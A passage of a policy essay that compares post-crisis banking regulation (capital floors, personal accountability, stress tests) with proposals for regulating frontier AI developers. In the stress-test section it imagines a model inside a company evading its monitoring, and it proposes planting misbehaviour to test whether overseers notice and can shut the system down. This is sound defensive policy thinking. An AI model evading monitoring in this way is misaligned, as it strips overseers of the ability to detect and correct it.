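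The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, which its vice chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, found that supervisors had noticed many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 supervisory findings still to fix, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had criticised its management of liquidity in 2021 and its board and risk management in 2022. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 but hadn't issued it when the bank collapsed seven months later. After the bank breached its own limit on interest rate risk, its managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would stay, which lowered the reported risk.

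Barr partly blamed a 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own later rules, which relaxed requirements for banks of this size and, he argued, made supervisors less assertive. This conclusion supported the stricter rules he favoured. But the Fed was also criticising its own staff in the review, and the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, likewise found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate their concerns.

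Silicon Valley Bank failed fifteen years after Bear Stearns, and the United States had rewritten its banking laws in between. Supervisors had more staff, better information and a long list of findings, but nobody forced the bank to change in time. This suggests that AI rules should specify in advance what happens when a finding goes unresolved. For example, a law could bar a developer from releasing a more capable model until it has fixed a serious fault that evaluators found in the last one. Officials could still make exceptions, but the release would remain blocked if they did nothing, whereas Silicon Valley Bank could carry on until the Federal Reserve intervened.

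Amodei would let the government block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his outline, which would subject such decisions to "a well-defined administrative process". This protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it could also take as long as the enforcement agreement with Silicon Valley Bank. That agreement took seven months, in which time a developer can release several models.

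### Managers who answer personally

By 2013 the FSA had punished only one senior manager for HBOS's failure, Peter Cummings, who had run the bank's corporate lending. It fined him £500,000 and banned him from the industry. A parliamentary commission complained that other bankers had escaped punishment because nobody could show who had been responsible for what.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, tries to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The bank gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and the regulator must approve the manager. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had originally put the burden of proof on managers, but the government removed this before the regime began. A separate criminal offence covers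 reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

UK regulators have brought few cases under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. In a survey for the Authority's own evaluation in 2020, about 95% of respondents said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were answering their own regulator. The regime may have made managers more careful, or it may mainly have made them keep better records of the care they took. In 2025 the government and regulators began consulting on how to lighten it.

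An AI version would need a list of jobs that carry responsibility for catastrophic risk, an authority that approves the people who hold them, and a penalty that the company can't pay on their behalf. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its scaling policy, but no regulator approved the appointment. New York may be closest to having the means to do this. Its Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the RAISE Act, already makes financial companies' top executives sign an annual statement about compliance with its cybersecurity rules. It could try to require a similar statement about safety frameworks.

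But "reasonable steps" is itself a principle, and its meaning depends on what competent people in the industry usually do. In 2006 a bank's risk manager could have followed every accepted practice and still approved a model that was badly wrong. Personal liability works best against managers who ignore a known duty, as Abarca's regulator said he had with outsourcing, and will do less where the whole industry is mistaken.

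Regulators also raised fines for companies. According to Black, the FSA's penalties rose 53% in 2009–10, and from March 2010 it could base them on up to 20% of a firm's revenue from the business concerned. If Citigroup's European bond business had brought in £200 million, the fine could have been £40 million on top of repaying the profit. The 2004 trade would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of punishment was below about 20%, instead of 71%. The EU's AI Act also ties its maximum fine to turnover, but California's law doesn't.

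### The leverage ratio and the output floor

The reforms discussed so far are meant to improve people's judgement. Basel III, the Basel Committee's set of post-crisis standards, also contains two limits that apply regardless of how good a bank's judgement is.

One post-crisis reform is a minimum leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of total exposures. Under this rule, Northern Rock, with £113.5 billion of assets, would have needed about £3.4 billion, more than twice its minimum under Basel II.

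The output floor lets banks keep using their own estimates but limits how much they can gain from them. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the Basel Committee's standard weights. If the first total is less than 72.5% of the second, the bank must use 72.5% of the second.

Take the bank from the earlier examples, with £100 billion of mortgages. The standard weight is now 30% for a mortgage worth between 60% and 80% of the home's value, so the floor is 72.5% of 30%, or 21.75%. At the same 8% requirement:

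| Method | Risk weight | Capital on £100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's estimate, 0.5% default | 15.6% | £1.25 billion |
| Same estimate with the output floor | 21.75% | £1.74 billion |
| Bank's estimate, 1% default | 25.1% | £2.0 billion |
| Standard weight | 30% | £2.4 billion |
| 3% leverage ratio | None | £3.0 billion |

Banks must now hold buffers on top of these amounts. If the true default rate is 1% and the bank reports 0.5%, the floor makes up nearly two-thirds of the missing capital. The floor also changes the bank's incentives, because once it applies, lowering the estimate further doesn't reduce the capital the bank must hold.

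Because mortgages are fairly safe, the leverage ratio is the strictest limit on this bank, which gives it a reason to switch to riskier loans. Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang studied European banks and found that those below the new requirement did take somewhat more risk, but the extra capital more than offset it, so the banks became safer overall. Neither limit would have exposed the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, because its leverage ratio was about 8% and its bonds were safe from default.

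The leverage ratio is in force in Britain, the EU and the United States, though in November 2025 American regulators loosened the stricter version for their largest banks. They argued that it discouraged those banks from trading government bonds. The output floor has moved more slowly:

- The EU began phasing it in at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, governments can allow lower weights for the safest mortgages.
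- Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version several times. In January 2025 it set a start date of 1 January 2027, with the full floor in 2030, and said it wanted to see first what the United States would do.
- American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, met fierce opposition from banks and decided to write a new one. A separate law already makes the largest banks meet a requirement based on standard weights as well as any requirement based on models.

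The Basel Committee agreed the output floor in December 2017, but its implementation has been delayed, so there is little evidence about whether it works. Britain delayed it partly out of concern for competitiveness, which had also influenced its regulators before the crisis.

### Compute and capability triggers

The compute threshold is the closest thing in AI law to a leverage ratio, because an official can count the operations used in training without asking the developer how dangerous the model is. But the threshold only determines which models the law covers. It doesn't require developers to hold more capital, or anything comparable, as their models get larger.

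Schuett and colleagues call compute a proxy for capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. They therefore see a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by a risk assessment that determines what else a developer must do. A compute threshold has a practical advantage over a test of dangerous abilities because a developer can predict how much compute it will use before training begins, whereas some abilities appear unexpectedly during training.

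A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He said its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports him: on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the price will probably fall. A law can address this by adding a second test, as California does with its revenue threshold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's published framework also combined compute with revenue or spending and called for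 a yearly review.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, a limit more like the leverage ratio. Such a cap would slow progress directly and wouldn't depend on anyone's estimate of a model's danger. Officials would still have to work out which computing counts as research, and companies would have good reason to label their research computing as something else.

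Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a "significantly" more capable model to help build later ones. A fixed number of days is a bright-line rule, but someone must judge which models meet that description. Lifland's modelling suggests that applying such a wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though he stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

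An output floor for AI would be based on capabilities instead of compute. A public body would run a standard test, and any model above a set score would need at least a specified level of security and monitoring, whatever the developer's own assessment concluded. This would address the main weakness that the German loan data revealed. Government institutes already test models by agreement, but their results don't set legal minimums. The test would also have to keep distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones, and by August 2026 Anthropic's models were scoring near the top of the company's best tests for automated research.

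### Giving several assessors the same model

After the Basel Committee's exercises, European law began requiring banks that use internal models to report each year the risk estimates those models produce for the same hypothetical portfolios and borrowers. The European Banking Authority publishes the spread of results, and national supervisors must investigate banks whose estimates are unusually low without good reason. This comparison gives supervisors evidence to examine before any loss occurs. But it can't reveal an error that all the banks share, and after a decade of these exercises, banks' estimates for identical portfolios still differ.

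The banking exercise compares the people and methods that judge risk, whereas running one test on many AI models compares the models. The closest AI equivalent would give several developers' safety teams the same model and the same evidence, then ask each team whether the model was safe to release. If one company's team consistently found less danger than the others, a regulator would know to examine that team's judgments more closely.

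Some comparative testing of AI models already takes place. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. In 2024 the British, American and Singaporean safety institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results, much as they had when fifteen banks assessed a hypothetical portfolio in 1994. To go further, companies would have to share unreleased models or detailed evidence with competitors, or with an institute they trust to keep both secret. Banks don't have this problem, because they can assess a hypothetical portfolio without disclosing anything confidential.

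### Stress tests

In early 2009 American regulators asked the 19 largest banking groups to estimate their losses in a deep recession. The regulators challenged the estimates and published a result for each bank. Ten banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, and most raised it from investors. Investors had reason to believe such unflattering results, and the government had promised to provide any capital that banks couldn't raise.

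European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and found a total shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. A stress test is useful only if its scenario is severe enough, and an authority has a reason to choose a mild one if bad results would cause it serious trouble.

The test can also go out of date. Before 2008, American law required the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to pass a stress test that their regulator had published in full. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) found that the regulator never re-estimated the model while it was in use, even as mortgages became riskier, and that the test assumed too small a fall in house prices. Both companies still met their capital requirements shortly before the government took control of them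 in September 2008. The Federal Reserve now uses its own models to test banks, but after banks sued over the lack of transparency, it proposed in 2025 to publish those models and consult on its scenarios. The changes would be fairer, but they would also help banks prepare for the test rather than for a crisis.

In an AI stress test, a regulator would choose an emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights or the discovery that a model already working inside the company was evading its monitoring, and make the developer show that it could cope. The regulator could plant misbehaviour in a test system without warning the monitoring team, then record how long the team took to notice and whether it could shut the system down. California already requires developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but not to show an official that the response works. Stress testing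 may be the easiest of the banking reforms to adapt, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Its weakness, as in banking, is that someone has to imagine the right emergency.

### How much a safe record can prove

Capital is convenient to regulate because £1 of it absorbs £1 of loss from any cause. A supervisor can add up a bank's risks from mortgages, trading and fraud and compare the total with the bank's capital. AI risks have no such common unit. A good score on a test for biological weapons doesn't make up for a bad one on cyberattacks, and a developer can't hold a reserve that absorbs a model's escape the way capital absorbs a loss. Its money or insurance can compensate victims, but only after the harm and only up to a limit.

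AI also lacks a record of losses. Suppose a developer says that its models have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* years without one would be 0.999^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. The developer would therefore need about 3,000 years of comparable operation without a catastrophe to support its claim at 95% confidence. Shorter records prove much less:

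| Record without a catastrophe | Yearly risk it rules out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 years | Above 53% |
| 20 years (five developers for four years) | Above 14% |
| 300 years | Above 1% |
| 3,000 years | Above 0.1% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the risk stays the same. A safe year with one model is weak evidence that a much more capable successor will be safe.

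Banks can't directly test the Basel formula's once-in-a-thousand-years standard either, but they have records of thousands of ordinary defaults. Researchers have used such records in Germany to check banks' estimates for bias. AI has no accepted formula that connects small, frequent failures to rare catastrophes.

A regulator can still test narrower claims. If a developer says that its filters let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, an evaluator can send 3,000 typical requests. If none get through, the evidence supports the claim at 95% confidence. The test might take an afternoon. It wouldn't cover a determined attacker, who looks for the unusual request that works, but it would have a good chance of revealing filters that weren't running at all, as in the gap that Anthropic missed for eleven months.

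The lack of data also weakens the case for leaving judgement to companies. Economists call it "Knightian uncertainty" when nobody can put reliable odds on an outcome. Scholars of new governance had thought their approach suited such uncertainty because regulators and companies would learn by experimenting. After the crisis, Ford warned that flexible regulation might not be enough under these conditions and might not be "the wisest" response in the short term. She was writing about finance, but the argument seems stronger where a failed experiment could be a catastrophe.

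### Principles first, or rules first

Schuett and colleagues wanted governments to start with principles partly because specific rules can quickly become obsolete. One of their examples is a requirement to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would tie every developer to that technique even after researchers had found something safer. They also thought that many safety practices were too new to standardise, and that developers were best placed to improve them and could cope with some legal uncertainty.

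The banking record supports their worry about obsolescence, as the Fannie Mae test shows. It gives less support to their assumption that regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. German supervisors assessed and approved banks' models, which still produced estimates that were too low. METR's reviews are more encouraging because METR found real weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence, but it needed unusual access and several months of staff time.

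Governments have also followed only part of the advice, which called for close oversight and more expert regulators from the start. New York dropped its principle against unreasonable risk, and the Institute for Security and Technology's criticism of OpenAI's plan suggests that capacity remained a problem in 2026. Without that oversight and expertise, starting with principles looks much more like the FSA's approach to large banks.

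Lifland prefers compute caps, which in effect reverses the order, with a crude limit now and finer judgements later. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over how to use that power. Both sides agree that the risks are poorly understood, but Schuett and colleagues conclude that detailed rules would probably be wrong, while Lifland concludes the same about case-by-case judgements. Experience in banking suggests combining the two approaches. Canada's supervisors used broad standards together with a cap on assets, though other advantages may explain why Canadian banks survived.

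### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments by the company, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. It would require much of what Anthropic does voluntarily. Sacks calls this "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the requirements, and that the requirements don't suit the many small, customised models that businesses use.

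Compliance weighs more heavily on small firms. Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely (2016), of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that it took up nearly 9% of non-interest expenses at the smallest American banks, compared with about 3% at banks with $1–10 billion of assets. A company that helps to write such rules can therefore gain from them even if it believes in them. Before 2008, though, large banks mostly used their influence to get looser requirements. A regulator should therefore consider how a company's proposal would affect the company itself as well as its rivals. Amodei's proposal would let officials stop Anthropic from releasing or training a model, which suggests that its aim is not only to burden start-ups.

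The usual answer to the problem of fixed costs is to exempt small companies, as California does, but such exemptions can last too long. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in about two years, and stricter requirements took effect only after a delay. An AI start-up could grow even faster, so its exemption should end as soon as it trains a frontier model, rather than after several quarters of high revenue.

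Sacks has also objected that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicts long queues for approval and a handicap against China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits. Queues are a real danger if an agency is understaffed, but approving models automatically when it misses a deadline would remove the protection when the agency is busiest. The argument about China resembles the one about London and New York. Bank regulators responded to that one with common international standards, but these took years to agree, and countries still delay applying them while they wait to see what others do. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will probably require an agreement with China, whereas Amodei says much less about one.

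Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants both. He says that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued, and that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An advantage of liability over most banking reforms is that nobody has to predict the harm, because a court can judge it after it happens. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Northern Rock's shareholders lost everything when the government nationalised the bank, and the prospect of that loss hadn't made its directors borrow more cautiously.
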